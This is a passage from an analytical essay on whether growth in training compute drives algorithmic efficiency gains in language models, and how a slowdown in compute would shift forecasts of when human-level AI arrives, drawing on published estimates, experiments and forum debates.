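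Mark Xu, another commenter, answered that every algorithm has a range within which more compute helps a lot, and beyond which it helps little. A new algorithm may be only slightly better than an old one within the old one's range. Its main advantage is a wider range, so performance can keep rising with compute, and Xu would credit most of that rise to hardware. Kosoy replied that this assumes researchers find the right algorithm soon after the hardware for it appears. It also assumes that performance keeps rising smoothly as one algorithm replaces another, which she found suspicious.

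Her objection is good. If ELIZA-style programs stop improving at some point, the compute added since then has been useful only because somebody invented other algorithms. How we divide credit between two necessary inputs is partly a matter of convention. For a forecast, it matters most whether the next algorithm would have come without the next computer.

In chess, estimates of how much software contributed relative to hardware depend heavily on the standard of play chosen. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, compared a modern program with Fritz, which won the computer chess championship in 1995. Modern algorithms would have won that tournament with about 50 times less spending on compute, and modern hardware with well over 1,000 times less. Measured in doublings, software contributed at most 57% as much as hardware, near the bottom of Grace's range. Software mattered far more for reaching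 the standard of 2015, because the old programs could hardly reach it with any amount of compute.

Shulman argued that new algorithms work badly on old machines, and took this as a sign that programmers adapt their methods to new hardware. Charlie Steiner replied that Stockfish, a modern chess program, beat older programs on equal hardware, except on computers too old to have enough memory to load it. At least in chess, many of the better ideas would have worked years before anyone had them. This doesn't settle whether programmers could have found those ideas without faster computers to test them on.

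Adam Shimi, defending Yudkowsky, added that compute might be the best evidence available about AGI's date and still be poor evidence. The record of Ajeya Cotra's forecast, the essay's main target, partly supports him. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, her report correctly predicted the gains from scaling, but its central date, in the 2050s, no longer seems plausible.

### Money, and causes that run the other way

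Compute and algorithms could also improve together without either causing the other. Growth in the technical workforce could explain both, since it provides more engineers to design better chips and more researchers to design better methods. Investment could also explain both, since a laboratory with more money buys more chips and hires more researchers. Whitfill and colleagues find it plausible that a single investment process drives both compute and staff.

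Better algorithms might also cause the growth in hardware. They make better products, and the sales or prospects of those products attract money for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include such loops in their fuller models and think they obviously operate inside AI companies already. They note that these companies still fund most of their spending with outside investment, so investors' expectations probably matter more than current revenue.

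The various explanations lead to different forecasts if compute stops growing:

| Main cause of the link between compute and algorithms | Algorithmic progress when compute stops growing |
|---|---|
| More compute allows more or larger experiments | Continues, but slows at a rate that depends on β |
| Methods pay off, or show their worth, only at scale | Stops once laboratories use the best methods for their existing machines |
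| Researchers direct their work to the hardware they have | Slows, then partly recovers as they look for methods that suit small runs |
| Research labour drives both | Continues while the number of researchers keeps growing |
| Money drives both | Slows if funding has dried up, and otherwise continues |
| Better algorithms attract spending on hardware | Continues as before |

If hardware growth levels off, the cause will affect how much we can learn about hardware's role in algorithmic progress. If investors lose interest, laboratories will buy fewer chips and hire fewer researchers, and it will be hard to tell which cut slowed algorithmic progress more. A shortage of memory or electricity would be a better test, because laboratories could still raise money and spend it on researchers and training data. If algorithmic progress dropped sharply anyway, the slowdown in hardware growth would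 be the most likely explanation.

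## Does compute or time explain the gains in algorithms?

The best-known estimate of algorithmic progress in language models treats it as a function of time. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected test results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted an equation in which a model's prediction error falls as the model and its training data get larger, and in which a given amount of either reduces error more each year. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

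Extending roughly that pace from 2014 to 2023 gives their 22,000-fold gain. Later papers often give the period as 2012–2023, which is the span of the data. Ho and colleagues called the extrapolation naive. In their data, no newer model matched an older one's performance while using even 10,000 times less compute, although that may be because hardly anyone trained very large models in the early years.

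They estimate that compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, a little under two-thirds of the growth in effective compute. In a second calculation, which averages each factor's contribution to the fall in error, compute accounts for 60 to 95% and algorithms for 5 to 40%. Both calculations assume that algorithms improve with time. If compute produced some of those improvements, its share is larger.

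### Two trends that rise together

Suppose that algorithmic efficiency triples every year while training compute grows 4.1-fold, the rate Gundlach and colleagues use for notable models. Efficiency might triple each year whatever happens to compute. Or it might have no trend of its own and gain 0.78 doublings for every doubling of compute. Write A for efficiency, T for training compute and t for years, and let

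ln A = at + b ln T.

If compute grows steadily, then ln T = gt and ln A = (a + bg)t. The trend in A therefore determines only the sum a + bg, and all values of a and b that give that sum fit equally well.

Models that depart from the trend, such as a small model trained late or a large one trained early, could separate the effects of compute and time. Ho and colleagues had some of these models, but too few to separate the effects. They tried versions of their equation in which better methods changed how steeply error falls with scale, so that a method's benefit depended on the amount of compute used. Those versions predicted held-out results nearly as well as the one they preferred.

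Laboratories also see how well their methods work before choosing how much compute to use. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that the 2024 equation assumes every laboratory has the same algorithms in any given year. If developers with better methods use less training data, the equation will underestimate the effect of data and attribute some of it to the passage of time. If they use more data, the error is reversed. In simulations with a true rate of 45% a year, Whitfill got estimates of 93% in the first case and 16.5% in the second.

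There is little evidence on which case applies. In experiments that keep the algorithm fixed, error falls with the amount of data raised to a power of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gave 0.04. They divide by this exponent to get the yearly rate of progress on a logarithmic scale, so their rate could be about nine times too high. A rate nine times lower would lengthen the halving time from eight months to six years and reduce the 22,000-fold gain to about threefold.

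A threefold gain is hard to believe, because the switch to the Transformer alone gave more than that in direct experiments. Whitfill presents the factor of nine as a first pass and notes that the exponents could differ for many other reasons. Still, Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, has since written for Epoch AI that the criticism is "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

One partial remedy is to measure the effect of compute among models built with the same methods and data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places 179 models on a single capability scale, using their scores on 38 benchmarks. Within each generation of Meta's Llama models, only the compute differed, so the slope of capability against compute measures the effect of compute alone. After subtracting that effect from the progress of leading models, the compute needed for a given capability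 fell about sixfold a year in this analysis. The range was 1 to 50, and it depended heavily on which generation was used to estimate the slope.

This approach removes the direct effect of compute on capability but then plots the remainder against time. The remainder would look exactly the same if methods had improved because compute was growing. Ho, Denain and colleagues also assumed that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, because they had too little data to test this.

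### Rebuilding ten years of methods

Gundlach and colleagues took a more direct route. They trained models with old and new methods and measured the difference.

The first experiments were ablations, in which researchers swap one component of a model for an older version, retrain the model and measure how much more compute it needs. The model was a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The largest gain, 87%, came from rescaling the signals before each processing step instead of after it. A newer optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, gave 67%, and a better way of encoding word order gave 44%. A different activation function, which shapes each unit's output, gave 17%. Changes to the schedule that sets the size of each adjustment gave less than 5%.

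The gains overlapped, so combining improvements from separate ablations is likely to exaggerate the total. Multiplying the separate results for four of the changes predicts that a modern Transformer is 3.55 times as efficient as a 2017-style one, but a direct comparison found it only 1.33 times as efficient. Against the LSTM, the predicted gain was 21.7-fold and the measured one 7.9-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare an ablation to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which would probably run worse than the Model T did.

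Some changes were too hard to test on small models, so their estimates come from other papers: about 2-fold for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, 3-fold for better data and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into pieces. With these included, the total at small scale is about 76-fold, and the 22,000-fold estimate is 290 times larger than that.

They then tested whether scale explained the missing gains by training LSTMs and Transformers of up to 29 million parameters. Part of any model's prediction error is unavoidable, because no model can predict text perfectly. Their fitted curves imply that ten times more compute cuts the avoidable part by 19% for a modern Transformer and by 14% for an LSTM. A 2017-style Transformer improves almost as fast as the modern one, so the switch from the LSTM changed the rate of improvement much more than the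 refinements made after 2017. By extrapolation, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM is about 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017 and several hundredfold at those of 2023.

The gain from another change also depends on scale. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model 5.4 times as large and use only 1.9 times as much data. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed, with a model called Chinchilla, that model size and data should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2 each. The 2020 advice wasted little compute at the scales where Kaplan and colleagues had tested it, but the waste grew in larger runs.

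The total comes to 3,360-fold for a run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which Gundlach and colleagues take as typical of notable models in 2023:

| Change | Gain | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to Transformer, with the 2020 recipe | 352-fold | 72% |
| From the 2020 recipe to equal growth of model and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |

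The first two rows depend on scale and make up 88% of the total. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain from all the changes might be only 20-fold. Chips that double in performance every two years improve 32-fold in a decade, so hardware may have improved faster than algorithms for very small models.

Ho and colleagues also estimated the Transformer's contribution, at a median of 7.2-fold, or about a fifth of all algorithmic progress. Their equation made the gain nearly the same at every scale, 6.6-fold at 10²² FLOP and 7.2-fold at 10²⁵. The other four-fifths or so would have to come from other inventions, many of which never existed if Gundlach and colleagues are right.

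### Progress compared with what?

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) describes a simple case in which developers switch from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018 and then change only the size of their training runs. By 2025, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times what it was in 2018. A statistician comparing new models with old ones would report another tenfold gain in algorithms since 2018, though nobody had improved the algorithms after the switch.

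Gundlach and colleagues calculate efficiency gains against two baselines for a real sequence of designs, mixture-of-experts Transformers trained with more compute each year. Their efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to the LSTM, but is always about twice that of an ordinary Transformer, so the growth rate relative to that baseline is zero.

A forecaster who extrapolates a "threefold a year" gain in algorithms has to state the baseline. If laboratories developed no new algorithms and only trained larger Transformers, the Transformers' advantage over the LSTM would keep growing, but training a model of today's quality would still take as much compute as it does now.

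The estimated rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the accuracy target. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) found that the compute an image classifier needed to reach 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months. For 84% accuracy, it halved every 5.4 months, and for 88%, every 0.67 months. These rates imply a 2.9-fold gain each year for the easiest target and a gain of about 250,000-fold for the hardest. The hardest target was close to the best performance anyone had achieved, and old methods could barely reach it with any amount of compute, so a small improvement in method looks like an enormous reduction in the compute needed.

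The comparison with the LSTM also gives a rough value for b. If compute grows 4.1-fold and the advantage grows 63% each year, each doubling of compute adds about 27% to the advantage, or about 0.35 doublings of efficiency, without any new ideas.

### How far small experiments can be stretched

These results come from very small models. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight V100s, an Nvidia chip from 2017. The LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so they extrapolated the curve by more than five orders of magnitude to get the 2023 figure. A small inaccuracy in the slope therefore causes a large one in the estimate. When they changed the gap between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured error at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The changes that depend on scale still accounted for most of the total.

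The LSTM's slope may also understate how well LSTMs can scale, because researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and almost nobody did the same for the older design. Tuning can make a large difference. For years researchers thought that a simple optimizer called SGD was much worse for Transformers than newer ones, until a 2025 study nearly closed the gap with the right settings. A similar discovery about LSTMs would shrink the 352-fold gain. On the other hand, the experiments could understate the Transformer's advantage, because the test passages were only 128 word-pieces long, and Ho and colleagues note that Transformers may do better on long passages.

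The study omits much of what laboratories do now. It ends in 2023, includes no experiments on data, and leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its own attempts. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that training models to reason through a problem at length improved results on some tests as much as about ten times more pretraining compute would have. Even for pretraining, their total is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate.

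The shortfall was absent from an earlier version of the paper, which gave a total above 20,000-fold, a nearly perfect match with Ho and colleagues. Epoch AI and Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) still quote that earlier total. It ran to 2025 and to higher levels of compute, so the two totals aren't directly comparable.

The paper may understate the role of scale by treating the gain from mixture-of-experts models as a constant 2-fold. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, cites two papers in which the gain is larger and grows with compute. Their estimates differ widely, from 7-fold at 10²² FLOP in one paper to 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other.

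Cunningham and colleagues write that the study shows "conclusively" that a single multiplier for algorithmic efficiency is the wrong model. That word seems fair for the comparison between the LSTM and the Transformer, but it would be much too strong for the 88%, since nobody has trained an LSTM at anything like the scale that number refers to.

### What changes when compute stays the same

The cleanest test of whether time matters is to hold training compute constant and vary the year. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) did this by training models on combinations of public methods and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, then scoring them on ten fairly easy sets of questions. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and six years of better model designs reduced it 3.7-fold.

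The newest design with the newest data improved on the oldest pair by 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold, so these gains also overlap.

Most of the data gain came from selection. The 2019 collection contained about nine billion word-pieces from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The 2025 collection drew on the whole web, using a classifier trained to pick out the text most likely to improve a model. Patel and Han suspect that selection matters less for larger models, which can train on poor text without much harm. Forethought cites a paper in which filtering helps at low compute but makes results worse at high compute. If that is right, part of the data gain shrinks with scale while the Transformer's advantage grows, and a test at 10¹⁹ FLOP overstates how much data matters at the frontier.

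Patel and Han also argue that saving compute was not the main purpose of most work on model design. Very large training runs tend to break down because the numbers inside the model become too large or vanish, or because the chips run out of memory. Many of the best-known innovations let developers use more compute without such failures. Estimates of compute saved leave out almost all of the value of these innovations, though compute could hardly have kept growing without them. In these cases, better algorithms made more hardware usable, whereas the compute rule assumes that more hardware leads to better algorithms.

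A project called nanochat offers a check at the scale of GPT-2. Its model matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a 600-fold saving in seven years. Byrnes splits this roughly into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 2.5-fold from running the chips better, 5-fold from learning methods and 8-fold from data. Learning methods and data together come to 40-fold, or about 1.7-fold a year. Byrnes guessed at this split to see whether the total was plausible, so it is weaker evidence than Patel and Han's experiments.

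OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and does much better on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. Epoch AI puts the implied gain at two- to fivefold a year. But OpenAI had far larger models by the time it trained gpt-oss-20b, and developers often use large models to write training text for small ones. The usual count of training compute leaves out the compute spent on the large model, so gpt-oss-20b may have relied on more compute than its count includes.

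In the same Epoch AI article, Ho gives another reason to doubt that scale explains everything. Leading models became more capable in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute. Better data explains this more easily than an old invention becoming more useful in larger training runs. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A month of shared algorithmic progress can't account for that difference. OpenAI had better data or methods, or used its compute at a stage where it helped more, and a forecasting model that assigns one level of algorithmic quality to each year can't represent any of these advantages.

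### What it took to find the improvements

All these tests concern the compute in a training run. Finding a method may take far more compute than using it.

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, describes research done with Jack Sanderson and others at the University of Chicago for *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. They divided improvements into those that help even in small models and those that help only in large ones. They tested three of the first kind together on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and found a 3.5-fold gain. For the second kind, they used gains of 10- to 50-fold or more reported in other papers. Josephson estimates that the second kind accounts for perhaps 99% of the total gain so far.

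That 99% mostly reflects one invention, since nearly all the examples the team found were the Transformer or its derivatives. The team also sorted the improvements largely by reading about them, without testing each at several scales. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a Transformer needs, is a better example of how hardware can delay recognition of an improvement. Its inventors tested it in 2019 mainly on small models, where memory was seldom a problem, and its value became clear only as models grew.

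The error in the 2020 recipe for scaling probably had a similar history. Byrnes suggests it went unnoticed until 2022 because it did little harm before training runs became very large, and because finding it required many expensive runs. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has said that many ideas look good at small scale and fail at large scale, so a laboratory that can't afford large tests will also waste effort on ideas that don't work.

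Davidson objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though few organisations can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that "small" now means dozens or hundreds of H100s, which would have been a vast amount of compute for an experiment a few years ago. This is a good reply to the claim that small experiments are enough, but in making it Josephson concedes that most discoveries don't require a frontier-sized run.

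The most direct evidence comes from Peter Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, which lists 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates how much compute their developers needed. Among the innovations that took substantial resources, the compute required doubled every year. Yet about half of the 36 could have come from developers limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100s. The count is a poor measure of the innovations' value, because a few large ones matter more than dozens of small ones, but it makes it unlikely that invention would have stopped under either limit.

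DeepSeek, a Chinese company under American export controls, is the closest case to a natural experiment. It trained DeepSeek-V3 in 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800 chips, while Meta used 30.8 million on the more powerful H100 for Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek got strong results by using a mixture-of-experts design, a more compact form of attention and lower-precision arithmetic. The shortage of chips seems to have pushed its researchers to work on efficiency, as we would expect if researchers choose problems to suit their hardware.

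But DeepSeek was short of chips only compared with its rivals. If its chips ran at the share of peak speed usual for large runs, its training used as much as 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about ten times what GPT-3 used. Josephson adds that its most valuable techniques work best at scale. DeepSeek could also build on discoveries published by better-equipped laboratories, and Ho thinks that training on other models' outputs may have helped it catch up with OpenAI's early reasoning model. A company with fewer chips can use the leaders' work, but if compute stopped growing worldwide, the field as a whole would have no better-equipped laboratories to learn from.

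### Scale dependence can raise a forecast too

If past gains depended on growing compute, a forecaster might expect less progress at constant compute. Forethought estimates the difference using the older version of Gundlach and colleagues' results. With compute growing as it did historically, efficiency doubled about every seven months between 2017 and 2025. At a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have doubled about every 13 months. Almost all of the progress at constant compute came from a single event, the switch to the Transformer, without which the doubling time would be far longer.

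Forethought also makes the opposite case. Each level of compute may make a new set of useful algorithms available, and researchers have had much longer to search among those that work at 10¹⁸ FLOP than among those that work at 10²⁷. Slow progress at small scale would then be weak evidence about how much remains to be found at large scale. If compute rose to 10³² FLOP and then stopped, researchers might find many methods that work well at that scale but are of no use today.

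Delay can also make a discovery more valuable. Forethought imagines a world where nobody invented the Transformer before 2026. At today's scale, even a clumsy version would beat the LSTM so clearly that researchers could hardly miss it. More compute would therefore make up for poor judgement about which ideas to pursue.

The upward case should widen a forecast more than raise it, because it depends on algorithms nobody has seen, while the downward case is based on measurements, however uncertain. Both cases also rely on evidence from pretraining, and Forethought admits that the evidence for later stages of training is weak. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers probably needs scale, since a model that never solves a problem has no successes to learn from, and small models tend to stop improving earlier. But nobody has measured how the benefit of this training changes with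 compute.

### Used, found, or merely simultaneous

The claim that hardware drives algorithmic progress can mean that better algorithms need compute to deliver their gains, that researchers need compute to discover them, or only that algorithms improved while compute was growing.

The best-supported explanation is that algorithmic gains need compute to be realised. If each doubling of compute adds 0.35 doublings of efficiency through the Transformer's steeper slope, a fivefold annual increase in compute raises efficiency roughly 1.75-fold a year. If the total gain is threefold a year, everything else would contribute 1.7-fold. That is close to the 1.57-fold that Patel and Han measured at constant compute and the 1.7-fold in Byrnes's account of nanochat. So about half of the annual gain, on a logarithmic scale, may come from old inventions working better in larger runs. However, each figure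 is uncertain enough that the agreement is partly luck. The 700-fold gain that Cunningham and colleagues report for matching GPT-2's prediction error also implies 2.5-fold a year with no increase in scale.

It is much harder to tell whether discovering the other half required compute. A filter for web text may save compute in even the smallest training run, but its designers may have trained hundreds of models to develop it. Tests that hold the final run constant can't detect that earlier use of compute, because the researchers who invented the 2025 methods had 2025 hardware. Barnett's list suggests a good share of inventions needed little compute, while Josephson's examples suggest the most valuable ones needed a lot.

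Some gains may have coincided with the growth of compute without being caused by it, because the same funding paid for chips, researchers and data. Laboratories now spend billions of dollars on data, and one supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025. A chip shortage would leave this source of progress largely intact.

MTAIR's node is either true or false. If it is true, *a* is zero and all algorithmic progress depends on compute; if it is false, *b* is zero and all of it depends on time. The evidence fits neither setting well. A forecaster could use both terms, with *b* near 0.35 and *a* set to give 1.7-fold progress a year when compute is constant, then lower *a* to the extent that discovery also needs growing compute.

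## How the dates change if compute levels off

Suppose that a shortage of chips, electricity or money stops compute from growing after ten more doublings. Under the compute rule, only doublings of compute count as trials, so HLMI either arrives within those ten doublings or never arrives. If each year counted as a trial instead, the cumulative probability of HLMI would keep rising for as long as people kept trying to build it.

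### A ceiling on the probability

If C doublings of compute have passed without HLMI and the prior median is M doublings, the chance of HLMI in the next k doublings is k/(C + M + k). If compute levels off after those k doublings, this is also the chance that HLMI ever arrives. With C = 70 and M = 40, that chance is 8.3% for ten more doublings, 15.4% for twenty and 31% for fifty.

More optimistic priors raise the ceiling but don't remove it. For twenty doublings, the ceiling is 25% if the count starts at a run of 10²¹ FLOP, and about 31% under Davidson's prior, which spreads probability evenly over orders of magnitude.

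A forecaster could guess k, the total number of doublings before compute levels off, by starting with the 10.8 doublings that projected chip supply allows by 2030. If chips then kept getting cheaper for twenty years while the budget stayed flat, that would add 11 or 12 more. The total is about 22 doublings, which gives a 17% chance that HLMI ever arrives.

In Daniel Eth's *Paths To High-Level Machine Intelligence* (2021), the post that describes the compute rule, the MTAIR team warned that a levelling-off would make very long timelines highly probable. In most cases HLMI would be delayed rather than ruled out, because growth may well slow without stopping. In the base example, HLMI has an even chance of arriving within 110 more doublings. Those take 47 years at fivefold growth a year, about 190 years if budgets stay flat and only chips improve, and 275 years at one doubling every 2.5 years.

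The table compares the compute rule with a calendar rule based on 70 years of failure, with a median of 40 years. In the last two columns, compute grows fivefold a year for 8.6 years, or twenty doublings, and then slows or stops.

| Years from now | Calendar rule | Compute rule, fivefold growth throughout | Compute rule, then one doubling every 2.5 years | Compute rule, then no growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
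| 10 | 8% | 17% | 16% | 15% |
| 25 | 19% | 35% | 19% | 15% |
| 50 | 31% | 51% | 25% | 15% |
| 100 | 48% | 68% | 34% | 15% |

Even if compute stops growing, the compute rule gives a higher chance of HLMI than the calendar rule for the next 20 years. Counting in doublings therefore shifts probability from late dates to early ones, and someone who cares only about the next decade can almost ignore what happens afterwards.

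The median is much more sensitive. A forecaster who gives equal weight to the calendar rule and the no-growth version of the compute rule reaches a 50% chance of HLMI only after about 600 years, compared with 110 years under the calendar rule alone. The compute rule's probability stays at 15.4%, so the calendar rule's must reach about 85% for the average to be 50%. When MTAIR's node has a substantial chance of being true, the median date is a poor guide to when HLMI is likely to arrive.

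### Two spending paths to 2036

Extra doublings of compute raise Davidson's probability of AGI by 2036. With his central inputs (a first-trial probability of 1/300 a year and an X of 5), the probability is 7% if the largest training run in 2036 costs $100 million and 13% if it costs $100 billion.

Spending a thousand times as much doesn't quite double the probability, because it adds only ten doublings to the eleven already in the cheaper path. The increase is similar with his other priors, from 8.9% to 16% with the lifetime anchor and from 15% to 29% with the even spread. The calendar rule gives 4.2% on both paths.

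With Grok 4, compute has since grown nearly to the end of the cheaper path. If it stopped growing there, the same inputs would now give about a 0.2% chance of AGI in the remaining doublings. The more expensive path still has about ten doublings left, which give a 6% chance.

Davidson thought spending would probably depend on results, and that a $100 billion training run was plausible only if earlier systems had shown promise and made money. A forecaster who sees spending rise that far should therefore raise the probability of AGI, both because there will be more doublings of compute and because AI is evidently working well enough to fund them.

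Compute could level off because investors stop paying when new models disappoint them, or because laboratories with plenty of customers can't get enough chips. Both would mean fewer doublings, and the formula treats them alike, but only disappointing models would also give us more reason to think HLMI is far away.

Davidson's forecast to 2100 assumes a partial levelling-off. Spending on the largest run reaches $1 billion by 2036 and then stays there, and growth in the number of AI researchers falls from 11% to 4% a year. His central estimate, which combines trials in years, research and compute, rises to 8% by 2036 but only to 20% by 2100. The average increase is half a percentage point a year for the first 16 years and about a fifth of a point a year for the next 64. Some of this slowdown would have happened anyway, because each failure lowers the chance that the next trial succeeds.

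### When HLMI needs a known amount of compute

Other forecasts estimate how much effective compute HLMI needs and when a project will have it. Suppose a project needs eight orders of magnitude more than it has now, its compute grows fourfold a year (0.6 orders of magnitude), and its algorithmic efficiency grows 2.8-fold (0.45 orders). The careers charity 80,000 Hours gives similar rates, fourfold and threefold, in *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, last updated in October 2026. The assumed rates add up to 1.05 orders of magnitude a year, so the project reaches the required level in 7.6 years whether algorithmic progress depends on time or on compute.

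If compute stops growing after three years, the project will have gained 3.15 orders of magnitude by then and will need another 4.85. If algorithms improve with time regardless of compute, they close the gap in another 10.8 years, and HLMI arrives 13.8 years from the start. If hardware drives algorithmic progress, algorithms stop improving when compute stops growing, so the project stays at 3.15 orders of magnitude and never reaches HLMI.

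The evidence on past progress suggests that growth in compute explains only part of the gains in algorithmic efficiency. If each order of magnitude of compute adds 0.35 orders of magnitude of efficiency, compute accounts for 0.21 of the 0.45 orders of magnitude gained each year. The other 0.24, a 1.7-fold gain each year, might continue while compute stays constant. HLMI would then arrive after 23 years.

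The table adds two slowdowns that fall short of a stop. All figures are years from the start.

| Growth of compute after year 3 | Algorithms follow the calendar | Mixed case | Algorithms follow compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold a year | 7.6 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Twofold a year | 9.5 | 10.5 | 12.2 |
| 1.5-fold a year | 10.7 | 13.2 | 18.7 |
| None | 13.8 | 23.2 | Never |

The causal assumption changes the forecast date by less than three years if the logarithmic growth rate of compute halves, and by eight years if compute growth falls to 50% a year. The dates differ by centuries only when growth is close to zero.

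The estimate of 23 years in the mixed case could be too short, because researchers may find improvements more slowly without more compute for experiments. In the research equation of Whitfill and colleagues, β is the rate at which ideas become harder to find. If experiment compute stays constant after year 3, the equation gives a total of about 62 years when β is 0.25 and more than 500 years when β is 0.5.

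Epoch AI's interactive model shows that a forecast can have a long tail without assuming that hardware drives algorithmic progress. The model repeatedly draws random values for the compute requirement, spending, chip performance and algorithmic progress. Its algorithms improve over time regardless of compute, but they approach a limit. Spending on one training run also has a limit, with an 80% range of about 0.014% to 1.5% of world output ($16 billion to $1.7 trillion in 2023). Once spending nears that limit, it can grow only as fast as the world economy.

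With the default settings, transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution, has a 57% chance of arriving by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100. The probability reaches 50% in 2029 but doesn't reach 90% until 2084. It rises only six percentage points between 2050 and 2100 because most of the growth in spending and algorithms is over by then. Epoch AI cautions that models of this kind can overstate the chance of especially long timelines.

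### Whether the end of Moore's law matters

In the comments on MTAIR's post, one commenter, evidently a member of the team, doubted that the end of Moore's law was a real point of disagreement about when AGI will arrive. The team used "Moore's law" loosely to mean the roughly exponential growth in compute per dollar from ordinary silicon chips. The commenter asked to hear from anyone who would expect AGI by 2035 if this growth continued, but who thought AGI would probably take until 2050 because the growth would end before 2030.

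According to the reply, very few people would put it that way, but some may expect compute per dollar to grow strongly for several years and then less than a fifth as fast. If hardware is the bottleneck, moving the start of that slowdown by a few years could change their forecasts a lot.

The arithmetic supports the reply. If AGI would arrive in 2035 under Moore's law, five years' worth of growth remains in 2030. If the pace then falls to a quarter, that growth takes 20 years, and AGI arrives in 2050, the date in the question. If the pace falls to a fifth, AGI arrives in 2055. At that pace, starting the slowdown a year earlier delays AGI by another four years.

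Both commenters had the price of computation in mind, but today the same argument applies more strongly to budgets. If budgets stopped growing and chips kept improving, compute per project would double only about a quarter as often as it does now. If algorithmic progress follows compute, each year earlier that budgets stopped growing would delay HLMI by about three years. If algorithms triple in efficiency every year regardless of compute, the delay would be only about ten months. The date on which budgets stop growing therefore matters much more to the forecasts of people who think hardware drives algorithmic progress.

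### Soon, or much later

People often conclude from this kind of arithmetic that AGI will come either during the present period of fast scaling or much later. Leopold Aschenbrenner drew this conclusion in "It's this decade or bust", an addendum to the essay *I. From GPT-4 to AGI* in his series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wrote that he had once been sceptical of short timelines, partly because it seemed unreasonable to put so much probability on a single decade. Koene (2024) reprinted the addendum in *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI* and based his own argument on it.

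Counting orders of magnitude instead of years answers Aschenbrenner's old worry. At the rates in the example above, compute and algorithms together gain more than ten orders of magnitude in a decade, compared with less than two if budgets were flat and algorithms didn't improve. Someone with no idea how many orders of magnitude AGI needs should therefore consider it several times as likely to arrive in the fast decade as in the slow one, without believing that the present is special for any other reason.

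The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) makes the same argument in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, though he expects AGI somewhat later than many people in the industry do. He calls AGI timelines "very lognormal", meaning that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. For example, a lognormal forecast with a median of seven years might give a 10% chance of AGI within two years and a 90% chance within 25. Patel expects training compute to stop growing around 2030. Progress would then have to come mostly from algorithms, and the easy improvements would run out, at least within deep learning. He concludes that the yearly probability of AGI "craters", though he acknowledges that AGI would still be possible, only less likely each year.

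80,000 Hours expects a gentler change. It suggests that a shortage of chipmaking equipment could cut the growth of available compute to about 50% a year after 2029, and that slower compute growth would also slow algorithmic research. Progress that used to take two years would then take three to five, or five to seven if growth in the research workforce also slowed dramatically.

The range of three to five years fits the view that hardware drives some algorithmic progress, but well short of all of it. With compute growing fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute rises by 2.2 orders of magnitude in two years. If compute then grew by only 50% a year, the same gain would take 3.3 years with algorithmic progress that depends only on time, 4.3 years in the mixed case and 6.8 years with progress that depends only on compute.

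Suppose that AGI needs between 0 and 16 more orders of magnitude of effective compute, with every value in that range equally likely. While effective compute grows by 1.05 orders of magnitude a year, AGI has a 6.6% chance of arriving in each year, as seen from today. If compute stops growing after three years, the yearly chance falls to 2.8% if algorithms keep improving at a steady rate regardless of compute, 1.5% in the mixed case, and zero if algorithms improve only as compute grows. If compute instead grows by 50% a year from then on, the yearly chance is between 1.9% and 3.9%. The forecast comes close to a "bust" only if compute nearly stops growing and algorithmic progress depends on it.

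A falling curve can also exaggerate the expected slowdown. If AGI had a constant 15% chance of arriving in each year that began without it, the probability that it would arrive in exactly the tenth year would be only 3.5%, because it would probably have arrived earlier. Someone could draw that curve without expecting any slowdown. The argument depends on the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it hasn't arrived before then.

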